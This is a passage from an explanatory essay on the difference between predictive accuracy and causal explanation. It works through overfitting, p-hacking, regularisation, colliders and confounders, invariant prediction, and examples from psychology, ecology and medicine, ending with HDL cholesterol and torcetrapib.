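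| | R² in the sample | True R² | R² on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 5 predictors that each correlate 0.4 with the outcome | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 50 people, 20 predictors that each correlate 0.1 with the outcome | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The true R² is what the equation would achieve if its coefficients were exactly right. In the second case, a researcher would report that the predictors account for 45 per cent of the variation. They can account for at most 7 per cent, and the fitted equation accounts for only 2 per cent among new people. Adjusted R², the usual correction for the number of predictors, would be about 0.07. That is still more than three times the fitted equation's R² among new people, because adjusted R² estimates how well the true coefficients would predict, and the researcher has only the estimated ones.

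Yarkoni and Westfall call the predictors in each simulation uncorrelated, which must be a mistake. Five uncorrelated predictors would give a true R² of 5 × 0.4² = 0.80, and twenty would give 20 × 0.1² = 0.20. The printed figures match predictors that correlate with one another at 0.4 in the first simulation and 0.1 in the second.

Even 0.02 overstates how well the equation predicts. It must be the squared correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which doesn't measure whether the predictions are too extreme. If the predictors are normally distributed, the equation's average squared error for new people is about 60 per cent larger than if the researcher had guessed the sample average for everyone.

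### Overfitting by the researcher

In many areas of psychology, researchers rarely use more than three or four predictors, so this kind of overfitting is often mild. Yarkoni and Westfall think p-hacking, which means choosing between analyses partly based on their results, does more damage. They describe it as overfitting by the researcher. A researcher can fit chance patterns in one sample, as a flexible curve can, for example by dropping some outliers, adding a control variable or switching to another measure of the outcome.

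Suppose a researcher has five independent ways to test for an effect that does not exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one test comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in 2011 that a moderate amount of this freedom can raise the false-positive rate above 60 per cent. When John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed psychologists, 56 per cent admitted to checking for significance while they collected data and stopping once they had it, and 38 per cent admitted to deciding whether to exclude data only after seeing how it changed the results. Readers cannot correct for this, because papers seldom list the analyses researchers abandoned.

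If such overfitting is common, many findings should fail to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychological experiments, and *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* reports that between 36 and 68 per cent of the replications succeeded, depending on how success is defined. Replications can also fail because the participants or materials were different, so these rates do not measure p-hacking alone. But *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* reports that nearly 100 per cent of published studies in psychology confirm their initial hypothesis, which is hard to explain unless researchers or journals were selecting results.

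### What larger samples revealed

The simplest remedy is to study more people, since chance patterns matter less in a large sample. Yarkoni and Westfall illustrate this with the search for genes that affect personality. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested genes they had chosen on theoretical grounds, and several studies found single variants that seemed to account for 3 to 7 per cent of the variation in a trait. One study linked a serotonin gene to anxiety and depression, and another linked a dopamine gene to novelty-seeking. Later studies, which routinely included more than 10,000 people, found extremely small effects or none.

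Small samples and a preference for significant results are enough to produce this pattern. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, which would make the gene seem to account for about 4 per cent of the variation. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of that size will report an effect at least that large, even if the gene does nothing. This is strong evidence that researchers should check their explanations on new data, but not that they should stop trying to explain, because the large studies addressed the same question as the small ones and had enough data to answer it.

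Yarkoni and Westfall's other example is a study of 692 European adolescents. Whelan and colleagues used behavioural, genetic and brain-imaging data from the age of 14 to predict who would be binge drinking at 16. They took care to avoid overfitting, and their best model classified 70 per cent of the adolescents correctly, compared with 55 per cent by chance. They had left out smoking at 14 because it predicted later binge drinking too well, with a correlation of 0.75. A clinician could have done almost as well by asking the 14-year-olds whether they smoked. Yarkoni and Westfall admire the study and use it to show that careful research tends to produce more modest results than those claimed for small brain-imaging studies.

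### Cross-validation and regularisation

Psychologists were recommending cross-validation by the late 1940s, but Yarkoni and Westfall found that it had largely vanished from the field. They also warned that it is easy to get wrong. Some researchers fit a model to one group, refit it to a second and call that cross-validation, when they should apply the exact equation from the first group to the second.

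A subtler mistake is to let the test cases influence the model. Imagine that 50 people have answered a questionnaire with 1,000 items. A researcher picks the 20 items that correlate most strongly with the outcome among all 50 people, then cross-validates a regression on those 20. Even if everyone answered at random, the model will seem to predict well, because the researcher used data from each test group to choose the items. The researcher should instead choose the items again for each test group, using only data from the people outside it. Machine learning has similar problems. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares psychologists' errors with those in machine learning, where people have also argued that some published claims cannot be taken at face value.

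Cross-validation detects overfitting, while regularisation reduces it by penalising complicated models. In a widely used version called the lasso, the researcher chooses the coefficients b1, …, bp that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (|b1| + |b2| + … + |bp|)

The researcher also sets λ, the size of the penalty. When the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.10, estimates of 0.50, 0.20 and −0.05 become 0.40, 0.10 and 0. The lasso thus accepts some bias in return for lower variance, the trade-off Shmueli described. When Yarkoni and Westfall simulated 100 people and 50 predictors with small effects, the lasso predicted better than ordinary regression over a wide range of penalties. With 1,000 people and 20 predictors, only five of which mattered, it had little or no advantage,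 and too large a penalty made its predictions much worse.

Researchers can cross-validate a causal model without altering it, but fitting it with the lasso changes the explanation, because the lasso understates effects by design and may drop a real cause altogether.

### A modest claim and a strong one

Yarkoni and Westfall make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that psychologists should check their explanations on new data. The second, stronger claim is that, "in a great many cases", research that treats explanation as a secondary goal would be more fruitful in both the short and long term.

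Yarkoni and Westfall state the strong claim in their introduction, but their conclusion is much closer to the modest one. In it they ask only for a relative shift of effort towards prediction. They deny that psychologists, except perhaps those in applied work, should put prediction ahead of explanation, and they call well-designed randomised experiments the gold standard for causal conclusions about the mind.

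The overfitting and failed replications support the modest claim very well. For the strong claim, Yarkoni and Westfall suggest that behaviour may be too complicated for any model people can understand, so psychologists will have to choose between accurate models and elegant ones. This may be true, but it is a conjecture. They also point out that machine learning advanced quickly once researchers began to compare models on shared data sets, and that most of the breakthroughs came from new theoretical ideas. But those researchers wanted accurate predictions, so their success does not show that the same approach produces explanations.

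Research on reading is a better precedent. Psychologists have tested successive models of how people read words aloud against large shared databases, and the models have accounted for more and more of the variation in performance. But many of those psychologists were building theories of reading and checking them against shared data, which is what the modest claim recommends.

Bzdok and Ioannidis's *Exploration, inference and prediction in neuroscience and biomedicine* (2019) gives the strong claim some support. They note that more than 50 years of biological research on the brain have definitively established relatively few causes of disease, and suggest that forecasting could help patients before the mechanisms are understood. But slow progress in explaining mental illness does not mean that predicting it would progress faster. They also report that few predictive tools in medicine had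 been rigorously validated, and that complex non-linear models had rarely improved much on simpler ones.

### Forecasts and interventions

Yarkoni and Westfall mostly use "prediction" to mean forecasting from observed values, P(Y | X=x). But therapists and teachers often want to know what would happen if they changed something, P(Y | do(X=x)). Adolescents who smoke at 14 are more likely to binge drink at 16, but this may be because they have friends who do both. If so, a programme that stopped them smoking might not affect their drinking. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because smokers in every test group would have the same sort of friends.

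The objection affects only one of Yarkoni and Westfall's two complaints about psychology. The other is that its findings often fail to replicate. In an experiment, the researcher sets the supposed cause, so a failed replication is a failed prediction about an intervention and counts directly against the causal claim. Overfitting distorts the results of both experiments and surveys, and new data can expose it in either.

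They also complain that psychologists rarely report how accurately they can forecast outcomes for individuals. For example, conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.19 with academic performance, and Yarkoni and Westfall reasonably ask what practical use that is. Knowing a student's conscientiousness would reduce the typical error in forecasting their grade by less than 2 per cent. But a school that hopes to raise grades by making students more conscientious needs to know how much grades would change if it succeeded, and cross-validating the correlation would not help it find out.

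### Explanations drawn from predictive models

Del Giudice accepts that psychology could gain from paying more attention to prediction. But he expects researchers who follow Yarkoni and Westfall's advice to commit the Prediction-Explanation Fallacy without noticing, even when they start with a purely predictive question. Most of his examples come from brain imaging. He counts careful description of a phenomenon as a kind of explanation.

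Luo and colleagues trained an algorithm to tell men's brains from women's by the shape of the cortex, and it was right 97 per cent of the time. They then used the algorithm's weights to identify the regions that differ most. The weights picked out only a few regions, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the main differences were in the frontal and limbic lobes. But the algorithm was designed to use as few regions as possible, so it would tend to pick out only a few even if small differences were spread across the whole cortex.

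Other researchers have made the opposite mistake. Eliot and colleagues compared a dozen studies that predicted sex from the brain, found that the algorithms relied on different regions, and took this as evidence against any consistent set of sex differences. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that emotions have no fixed signatures in the brain, made a similar argument about algorithms that identify emotions from brain scans. The patterns that distinguished emotions in one study did not do so in others, and she called such studies perhaps the strongest evidence for her theory. Del Giudice replies that many sets of regions can predict equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect, so we should expect this disagreement even if the differences in the brain were perfectly stable. The three emotion studies Barrett cited also had only 10 to 48 participants each. This evidence does little to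 support her theory, though the theory may still be right.

These cases bear on Yarkoni and Westfall's hope that prediction will lead to explanation. The two researchers suggest that if the lasso predicts an outcome better than ridge regression, which also shrinks coefficients but doesn't favour zeros, the outcome may have only a few causes. Del Giudice agrees that such comparisons can be informative but urges great care, because models with few predictors often predict well even when an outcome has many small causes.

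As a model gains parameters, its error on new cases typically falls and then rises, as the usual account of overfitting implies. But Del Giudice reports that the error often falls again once there are more parameters than cases. Large neural networks can therefore predict well with little bias, but they are hard to use as explanations because people can't easily understand them.

### Theory before data

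van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, think psychologists already spend too much time collecting regularities. An effect, such as people's slowness to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, is something to explain. The main task, in their view, is to explain capacities such as memory, language and reasoning. They compare building theories from a collection of effects to writing a novel by collecting sentences from random strings of letters. Most of the sentences would be useless, and many of the ones the author needed would never turn up.

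They use an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins to show what effects are useful for. One machine multiplies digit by digit, as children learn to do at school, and another multiplies by repeated addition. Both get the right answers. The second takes twice as long to work out 24 × N as 12 × N, while the first takes about the same time for both. An observer can work out from the timing which method a machine uses, but would know to measure it only if they already had the two methods in mind.

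Van Rooij and Baggio also argue that psychologists can improve a theory before collecting any data. Suppose the theory is that an animal can plan a route round any set of feeding sites so that the food provides at least as much energy as the travel uses. Stated mathematically, planning such a route is as hard as the travelling-salesperson problem, which every known method takes exponentially longer to solve as the number of sites grows. Five sites can be visited in 120 orders, and 20 sites in more than two million million million. No animal could have the capacity the theory describes. The theorist might therefore limit the theory to five sites, or to places where every site is rich in food. Each revision implies that the animal should start to fail under different conditions, which experimenters can test.

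Van Rooij and Baggio mainly criticise the hunt for effects, and they don't discuss machine learning as a route to theory. But a psychologist who searches for whatever predicts behaviour, much like one who collects effects, has no theory to show which regularities matter. This is a good reason to doubt the strong claim. It doesn't count against the modest claim, since van Rooij and Baggio want theorists to test the theories that survive. Their foraging example is also hypothetical, so it shows how the method would work but not that it leads to true theories.

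Oude Maatman, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that mathematical precision will not solve the main problem, that psychologists' data are compatible with too many theories. Precision does at least allow a theory to fail. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives the example of the hypothesis that stress impairs memory. If memory gets worse, researchers can blame overload, and if it gets better, they can say that stress improves focus. Cross-validation cannot test a theory that fits either result. *Productive Explanation* (2024) proposes that researchers turn a verbal theory into a formal model and see whether it produces the patterns found in data. A model could pass that test without forecasting any individual accurately.

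The dispute over what should come first continues. According to Rubin, Nak and colleagues argued in 2026 that it is futile to explain something before knowing whether it happens. Rubin replies that a tentative explanation can show researchers where to look. If men have higher self-esteem than women only in situations where men also have higher status, a researcher who hasn't considered this explanation might look in the wrong situations and find no difference.

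### From new people to new situations

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Yarkoni turned to a problem that the earlier paper's remedies do not solve. Psychologists usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but not their pictures, tasks or laboratories, although they mean their conclusions to apply to other pictures, tasks and laboratories too. One of his examples is the claim that describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise later. Many laboratories had jointly tested this on a large number of people, who all watched the same video of a robbery. The combined result gives a precise estimate of the effect for that video but only weak evidence about faces in general. Cross-validation between participants would not help, because the test group would have seen the same video. Researchers would have to use many videos and test the claim on ones they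 had held back.

Critics doubted that more variety was the answer. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) objects that nobody can define the full range of ways to measure a psychological concept, so researchers have nothing to sample from. *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that only a theory of what different situations have in common can justify a general conclusion. It adds that past behaviour is an especially poor guide in psychology because people act differently once they know more. For instance, a model of who falls for a fraudulent email may stop working after the news covers the fraud. A theory of how people learn to recognise fraud might predict the change, but researchers would still have to test the theory on a fraud they had not used to develop it.

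## How a causally wrong model can predict better

In Shmueli's example, leaving out a true cause improved the forecasts only because the sample was small. Even with unlimited data, a model with the wrong variables can predict better than the right one. This can happen when the model includes a collider or a mediator, or when a confounder is unmeasured.

### Adding a common effect

Suppose X is the amount of tutoring a pupil gets, Y is the exam score, and Z is how confident the pupil feels after seeing the result. Tutoring raises the score, and both tutoring and a good score raise confidence, so Z is a collider:

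Y = 0.5X + e

Z = X + Y + u

All the variables are measured from their averages. X and the two noise terms, e and u, are independent and have variance 1.

The causal effect of X on Y is 0.5, and with enough data a regression of Y on X alone will estimate it accurately. The variance of Y is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. X accounts for 0.25 of that, so R² is 0.2.

Adding Z provides a second clue to each pupil's score. The clue from the first equation is 0.5X, which misses Y by e. The clue from the second equation is Z − X, which misses Y by u. The two clues are equally reliable and their errors are independent, so the best prediction is their average:

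½(0.5X) + ½(Z − X) = −0.25X + 0.5Z

Averaging halves the error variance to 0.5, which raises R² to 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.6. The model with Z has three times the R² of the correct model, but its coefficient on tutoring has the wrong sign. Among equally confident pupils, those who had more tutoring got more of their confidence from it, so they tend to have lower scores.

More data only make the wrong coefficient more precise. With 100 pupils, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to −0.05, and with 10,000 pupils from −0.27 to −0.23. Cross-validation would favour the model with Z at both sample sizes, and that model would be the right choice for forecasting, because the confidence of new pupils also depends on their scores.

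If the school gave every pupil one more unit of tutoring, scores would rise by 0.5 and confidence by 1.5. Putting both changes into the equation gives −0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5, which is correct. Reading −0.25 as the effect of tutoring is a mistake, because it assumes that confidence would stay the same.

The same thing can happen when Z is measured before the exam and so could be used to forecast the score. Suppose that e is the pupil's ability and Z is the result of an earlier entrance test, with Z = 1.5X + e + u. Substituting the first equation into the original formula for Z gives exactly this, so the data would look the same. As before, adding Z raises R² to 0.6 and changes the coefficient on tutoring to −0.25. The data would also fit a third story, in which doing well in the entrance test itself raises the exam score and −0.25 is the real direct effect of tutoring. Records of X, Y and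 Z cannot be used to tell which story is true.

### Adding a variable on the causal path

*The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, an online chapter, works through an example from Richard McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking*. The example simulates 100 plants with an average starting height of 10 and gives half of them an antifungal treatment. The chance of getting fungus is 50 per cent for untreated plants and 10 per cent for treated ones. Plants grow by 5 on average without fungus and by 2 with it. The treatment works only by preventing fungus, so its average effect on growth is (0.5 − 0.1) × (5 − 2) = 1.2.

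The chapter fits three models of final height as a multiple of starting height. *Ulysses' Compass*, a companion chapter, compares them using WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC. Lower WAIC scores indicate better expected predictions.

| Predictors besides starting height | Estimated effect of treatment, as a share of starting height | WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 405.9 |
| Treatment | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.15) | 402.5 |
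| Treatment and fungus | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) | 361.3 |

For a plant of average height, the true effect is 0.12. The interval from the model without fungus includes this value. The model with fungus estimates the effect as zero, yet its WAIC is better by 41, about four times the standard error of the difference. This is because fungus is a very useful predictor. Someone who knew exactly how the simulation worked would forecast with an average squared error of 2.53 without knowing which plants have fungus, and 1 if they knew.

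The model is correct that treatment makes no difference between plants with the same fungus status, but a researcher who concluded from the zero that the treatment doesn't work would be wrong. The model also estimates that fungus reduces final height by 0.27 of starting height. Someone who knew that the treatment reduces the chance of fungus by 0.4 could multiply the two and get 0.11, very close to the treatment's true total effect. So the model explains plant growth quite well, and misleads only people who mistake its treatment coefficient for the total effect. A gardener deciding whether to treat a plant needs the total effect, because they can't yet know whether the plant will get fungus.

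### Leaving out a confounder nobody measured

McElreath also warns that a model chosen for its predictions may be confounded. Associations due to a common cause are real, and they improve forecasts as long as nobody intervenes and the future resembles the past.

Let U be how far behind a pupil was at the start of the year. Pupils who are further behind get more tutoring and lower scores:

X = U + v

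Y = 0.5X − 2U + e

U, v and e are independent and have variance 1, and v stands for everything else that affects how much tutoring a pupil gets. If nobody recorded U, a regression of Y on X gives a slope of −0.5, however many pupils there are. The table shows the average squared error of three ways to predict scores, first when families choose how much tutoring to buy and then when the school assigns the same range of amounts at random.

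| Prediction | Families choose | School assigns by lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5X, the true effect | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| −0.5X, the regression slope | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| The average score for everyone | 3.5 | 5.5 |

When families choose how much tutoring pupils get, forecasts from the true effect are less accurate than guessing the average every time, because they don't account for pupils with a lot of tutoring usually being behind. When the school assigns tutoring, the true effect gives the best predictions and the regression slope gives the worst.

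Adding another variable to the regression can make this problem worse. Suppose the school gave each pupil a tutoring voucher of random value v. Including v gives Y = −1.5X + 2v + e. Because X − v equals U, the two variables together determine how far behind each pupil was. The error falls from 3.0 to 1.0, but the bias in the coefficient on tutoring doubles from −1 to −2. Statisticians call this increase bias amplification.

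A researcher who used the same voucher as an instrument, a source of random variation in the cause, would get the right answer. Each extra unit of voucher raises tutoring by 1 and scores by 0.5, so the effect of tutoring is 0.5. On its own, the voucher accounts for only 7 per cent of the variation in scores.

*Causal Regularization* (2019) proposes shrinking a model's coefficients more than predictive accuracy would justify when the goal is a causal model. This would help in the example without the voucher, where moving the slope from −0.5 to zero would halve its error. But if the confounding were weaker and the slope were 0.2, shrinking it would move it further from the true value of 0.5. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are oversimplified and doesn't claim that its advice solves the hard problems of causal inference.

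### Comparing models with the same variables

With enough data, a predictive criterion favours any variable that adds information about the outcome. Measured confounders, mediators and colliders usually all add such information, so predictive accuracy doesn't show which of them a researcher should adjust for.

Scholz and Bürkner avoided this problem by comparing only models with the same variables. They simulated a treatment x that affects an outcome y, along with four other variables. One of them, z1, is a confounder. The second, z2, affects only the outcome, and z3 affects only the treatment. The fourth, z4, is a collider. They tried five sets of variables:

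| Variables in the model besides x | Estimate of the effect of x |
|---|---|
| z1, z2 | Unbiased and the most precise |
| z1 | Unbiased but less precise |
| z1, z2, z3 | Unbiased but less precise |
| z2 | Biased, because the confounder is missing |
| z1, z2, z4 | Biased, because the collider is included |

They fitted 60 models to each of their 28,800 data sets, which had 100 cases each. Each model combined one of the five sets of variables with a distribution for the outcome and a link function, which converts the sum of the predictors into a typical value of the outcome. They measured prediction by the probability a model gave to each case when that case was left out of the fitting. They estimated this with a fast approximation, which they checked on 100 fresh cases. They measured explanation by parameter recovery, which is how close a model's estimate came to the true effect.

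This table gives the percentage of data sets in which models that predicted better also estimated the effect with less error. The ranges cover the different scenarios.

| | Outcomes with only a lower limit | Outcomes with both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causally unbiased variables | 95 to 99 | 63 to 94 |
| Causally biased variables | 59 to 79 | 51 to 93 |

In some conditions the biased sets did as well as the unbiased ones. With one link function, the figures were 89 to 92 per cent for biased sets and 88 to 91 for unbiased sets. The difference was clearer when the true effect was zero. As predictions improved, the share of models that wrongly found an effect stayed near 5 per cent or fell with unbiased variables, but rose or stayed near 100 per cent with biased ones. A likely reason is that a model with a more suitable distribution estimates the wrong value more precisely.

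The comparisons were narrower than the paper's title suggests. When Scholz and Bürkner compared errors in the estimated effect, they used only models with the correct link function, so the models differed only in the distribution they assumed for the outcome. They also dropped about 7 per cent of the models because the fitting failed or the predictions were extremely bad. The percentages come from a multilevel model, which pulls the result for each data set towards the overall pattern and may make the results look more consistent than they were.

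Scholz and Bürkner see their results as support for Breiman and for Yarkoni and Westfall. The results do support using predictive accuracy to choose the shape of the outcome's distribution once researchers have settled on a sound set of variables. They don't justify using accuracy to choose the variables, and Scholz and Bürkner mention that adding a collider can improve prediction and worsen the explanation. Scholz and Bürkner leave open how well accuracy works for choosing between unbiased sets. In their graph, accuracy should usually work, since adding z2 improves both the forecasts and the estimate of the effect, while adding z3 improves neither.

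### Relationships that survive a change of conditions

Accuracy under changed conditions can sometimes identify causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) relies on the fact that an outcome's relationship with its direct causes stays the same when someone changes other parts of the system, while its relationships with other variables often change.

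In the example with confidence, suppose a second school measures confidence with a cruder questionnaire, so that the variance of u is 5 instead of 1. The model that uses tutoring alone has an average squared error of 1 at both schools. The model that adds confidence, fitted at the first school, has an error of 0.5 there but 1.5 at the second, which is worse than the 1.25 from guessing the average score. If the second school refitted this model, the coefficient on tutoring would change from −0.25 to 0.25.

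Averaging over both schools would not expose the problem, because a model fitted to equal numbers of pupils from each would still predict better if it included confidence (an error of 0.75) than if it did not (an error of 1). The cause can be identified by its stable relationship with the outcome, even if other variables would make the forecasts more accurate.

Peters and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

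1. Collect data from several environments, such as different schools or experimental conditions.
2. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors fit all the environments.
3. Discard the sets that fail, and name as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

Suppose the set of true causes is stable and each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5 per cent of the time. If the true set survives, any variable that appears in every surviving set must be a true cause. So the chance of naming even one false cause is at most 5 per cent. Researchers need to know that the outcome responds to its causes in the same way in every environment, but they don't need to know how the environments differ.

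If there is only one environment, the empty set passes automatically and the procedure identifies no causes. Two environments may not be enough either, because the cruder questionnaire doesn't change the distribution of exam scores and so the empty set still passes. Adding a third school where pupils get more tutoring on average would solve this, because scores would be higher there. Only the set containing tutoring alone would then pass, with the correct coefficient of 0.5. With data from just the first and third schools, the procedure would identify tutoring as a cause but could not determine whether its coefficient was 0.5 or −0.25, because the model that includes confidence is also stable when only the amount of tutoring changes.

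Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with experiments that disabled individual genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the altered yeast than in the unaltered yeast, so the empty set failed. Among cells with the same activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was not significant. That makes YPL273W a candidate cause, unless some set of genes without it also passes.

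*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends the method to other outcomes, including patients' survival time. It defines the environments by the number of other illnesses a patient has. The model with all the predictors was not stable across these environments, but age and cancer appeared in every set of predictors that was stable. This is evidence that both affect survival, but only if the number of other illnesses has no effect on survival except through the recorded predictors, which is a strong assumption for sick people.

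Hidden confounders are another difficulty, and Peters and colleagues mostly assume there are none. In the example where U is unrecorded, the regression slope is −0.5 when families choose tutoring and 0.5 when the school assigns it. With enough data, no set of predictors would pass, so the researcher would learn that an assumption had failed but not what the effect is. The number of sets also grows quickly, to more than a million with 20 predictors.

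Some medical researchers instead use causal knowledge to build forecasts that still work in other hospitals. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two approaches. Piccininni recommends predicting an outcome only from its causes. Lemmon and colleagues also allow its effects as predictors, for example by using the Markov blanket, which consists of an outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once a forecaster knows all of these, no other variable adds information about the outcome.

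In the tutoring example, the Markov blanket of the exam score includes confidence. A model that uses the whole blanket gives the best forecasts at the first school but fails at the second unless it is refitted. Using only causes avoids this failure but loses some accuracy, and for some tasks the loss would be too great. A doctor making a diagnosis, for example, has to rely on symptoms, which are effects of the disease.

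### Experiments that nobody has designed yet

Invariant prediction needs data from the changed conditions. Navarro argues that a good theory in psychology should apply to experiments unlike any that researchers have run, and that no statistical method can estimate how well a model will do in experiments nobody has thought of.

Navarro's example of a successful theory is the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which describes how animals learn that one event signals another. It fitted many known results, but Navarro is more impressed that it predicted new ones. One of these is overexpectation: if an animal has learned that a light and a tone each signal food, and then gets the usual amount of food after both together, its response to each weakens.

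Navarro also describes a failure from her own work. She and Michael Lee asked people how similar nine items were, made up of three shapes in three colours. The statistically best model placed the items in a four-dimensional space, with two dimensions for shape and two for colour. It did very badly at predicting how people would sort the same items into categories. People were paying attention to features such as whether an item was a circle, and none of the four dimensions corresponded to that. A model with six yes-or-no features predicted the sorting better, although the similarity ratings had given no reason to prefer it.

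In a later study of how people generalise from examples, a model's fitted values correlated above 0.9 with people's answers. Navarro and her colleagues largely ignored these correlations. They listed the main patterns in the answers, such as whether people generalised more or less after seeing more examples, and checked whether the model produced these patterns under most settings of its parameters. It produced most of them but missed one, a failure the high correlations had not revealed.

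She suspects that choosing models by precise fit often means choosing between their ancillary assumptions, the details a theorist must add to get numbers from a theory. Suppose that under one model an event always happens, while a rival model treats every possible success rate as equally likely. After 999 successes and one failure, the first model assigns the data a probability of zero and the second about one in a million. A Bayes factor, which compares these probabilities, therefore rules out the first model. Yet most scientists would say that the first model was nearly right, and wrong only in not allowing for an occasional error.

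*What factors are most important in finding the best model*, a reply to Navarro, argues that quantitative comparison is more principled than judging patterns by eye, and that researchers should use all the data, not just data from new situations. It also objects that there is no clear limit to which assumptions count as ancillary. The last objection is serious because a theorist who can blame any failure on an ancillary assumption never has to give up the theory. Researchers can reduce the problem by naming the ancillary assumptions before they see the results and refitting the model with different ones. If the model fails under every reasonable set of them, the theory is probably at fault.

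### The dispute in ecology

Ecologists often use AIC to choose between models of observational data and then interpret the selected model causally. In *Predictive models aren't for causal inference* (2022), Suchinta Arif and Aaron MacNeil argued that this can give biased estimates of causal effects. They recommended first drawing a causal diagram to decide which variables to adjust for. Addicott, Fenichel and colleagues criticized AIC on similar grounds in *Toward an improved understanding of causation in the ecological sciences* (2022). They pointed out that society wants ecologists to predict what will happen under new conditions, which requires knowledge of processes that a good AIC score doesn't guarantee.

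Nichols and Cooch (2025), in *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference*, agree that searching many variables for whatever predicts an outcome is useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. But they defend using prediction to test specific causal hypotheses, for example about what affects an animal's chance of survival. Ecologists do this by building a model of each hypothesis and comparing the models' predictions with observations.

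This works only if the hypotheses predict different observations. The three stories about tutoring and Z predict the same observations, but they differ on what would happen if someone raised Z directly, because scores would rise only in the story where Z affects them. Nichols and Cooch's argument is therefore strongest when ecologists can compare predictions before and after a change such as a hunting ban, as long as nothing else affecting survival changes at the same time.

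An experiment can make such a change deliberately, but some ecologists now use "causal inference" to mean only methods for observational data. Lizzie (2025), in *The Desperation of Causal Inference in Ecology*, recalls asking a student whether the term included experiments, and the student was certain it did not.

### How often medical researchers confuse the two aims

In *Prediction or causality*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields, nearly all published in January 2018. They found that 46 of the studies (26 per cent) mixed up prediction and causation in their aims, methods or conclusions. None of the 30 studies from general and internal medicine did so, but in some fields the share was as high as 40 per cent.

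The most common mistake in causal studies, made in 25 of 127, was to choose which variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome. This method can include mediators and colliders, and it can drop a confounder closely related to the treatment but only weakly related to the outcome. Many researchers do not see the problem. Ramspek and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 435 people at a blood transfusion conference, in which 40 per cent thought that automatic stepwise selection of variables was a valid way to adjust for confounding.

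In 14 of 47 prediction studies, the researchers interpreted predictors as causes, often suggesting that patients change them. One study built a dementia risk score and reported that a higher body mass index had some protective effect. Ramspek and colleagues warn that readers might conclude that obesity is good for them. If people who take more medicines are more likely to die, the same reasoning would wrongly imply that patients should stop taking theirs.

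Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, adapted the same criteria and found that 32 of 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis (80 per cent) confused prediction with causal explanation, a much larger share than in the earlier review. The later review covered a single topic and counted some additional mistakes, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has become more common since 2018. Of the 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 19 proposed interventions to change the predictors.

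Neither review checked how many of the causal conclusions were false. A researcher can choose variables badly and still get roughly the right answer. But as an example of the possible harm, Romo and colleagues describe how people early in the COVID-19 pandemic misread estimates from predictive studies as evidence that smoking protects against infection. This mistake led to fruitless research on nicotine and may have led some people to smoke more.

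Many authors avoid the word "cause" but still give causal advice. *The causal revolution needs scientific pragmatism* cites a study by Haber and colleagues of 1,170 articles on non-randomised research, published between 2010 and 2019 in 18 prominent medical and public health journals. Few articles had the stated aim of estimating a causal effect, but about 60 per cent recommended some action in their discussion sections.

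## Accurate predictors that are not causes in medicine and biology

Blood tests commonly measure LDL cholesterol, carried by low-density particles, and HDL cholesterol, carried by high-density particles. Both predict heart attacks, but in opposite directions. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, report that one standard deviation more LDL cholesterol was associated with 54 per cent higher odds of a heart attack, and one standard deviation more HDL cholesterol with 38 per cent lower odds. HDL particles can also carry cholesterol from the artery walls back to the liver, which offered a plausible mechanism for protection. Many researchers concluded that raising HDL cholesterol would prevent heart attacks.

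### Drugs and genes that raise HDL cholesterol

The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a trial seemed worthwhile because low HDL still predicted coronary events in patients whose LDL statins had already lowered. The trial enrolled 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took a statin, and about half, chosen at random, also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72 per cent and LDL had fallen by 25 per cent.

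That rise in HDL was nearly two standard deviations. If the association in Voight and colleagues' data were causal and held over a change that large, the odds of a heart attack would have fallen by about 60 per cent. Instead, cardiovascular events were 25 per cent more frequent in the torcetrapib group and deaths 58 per cent more frequent, and the organisers stopped the trial early.

The trial showed that torcetrapib was dangerous, but it did not isolate the effect of raising HDL. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and these side effects could have hidden a benefit from higher HDL. The rise in blood pressure was a poor explanation for the extra deaths, because patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose blood pressure rose less, according to the American College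 of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The cause of the extra deaths remained unknown.

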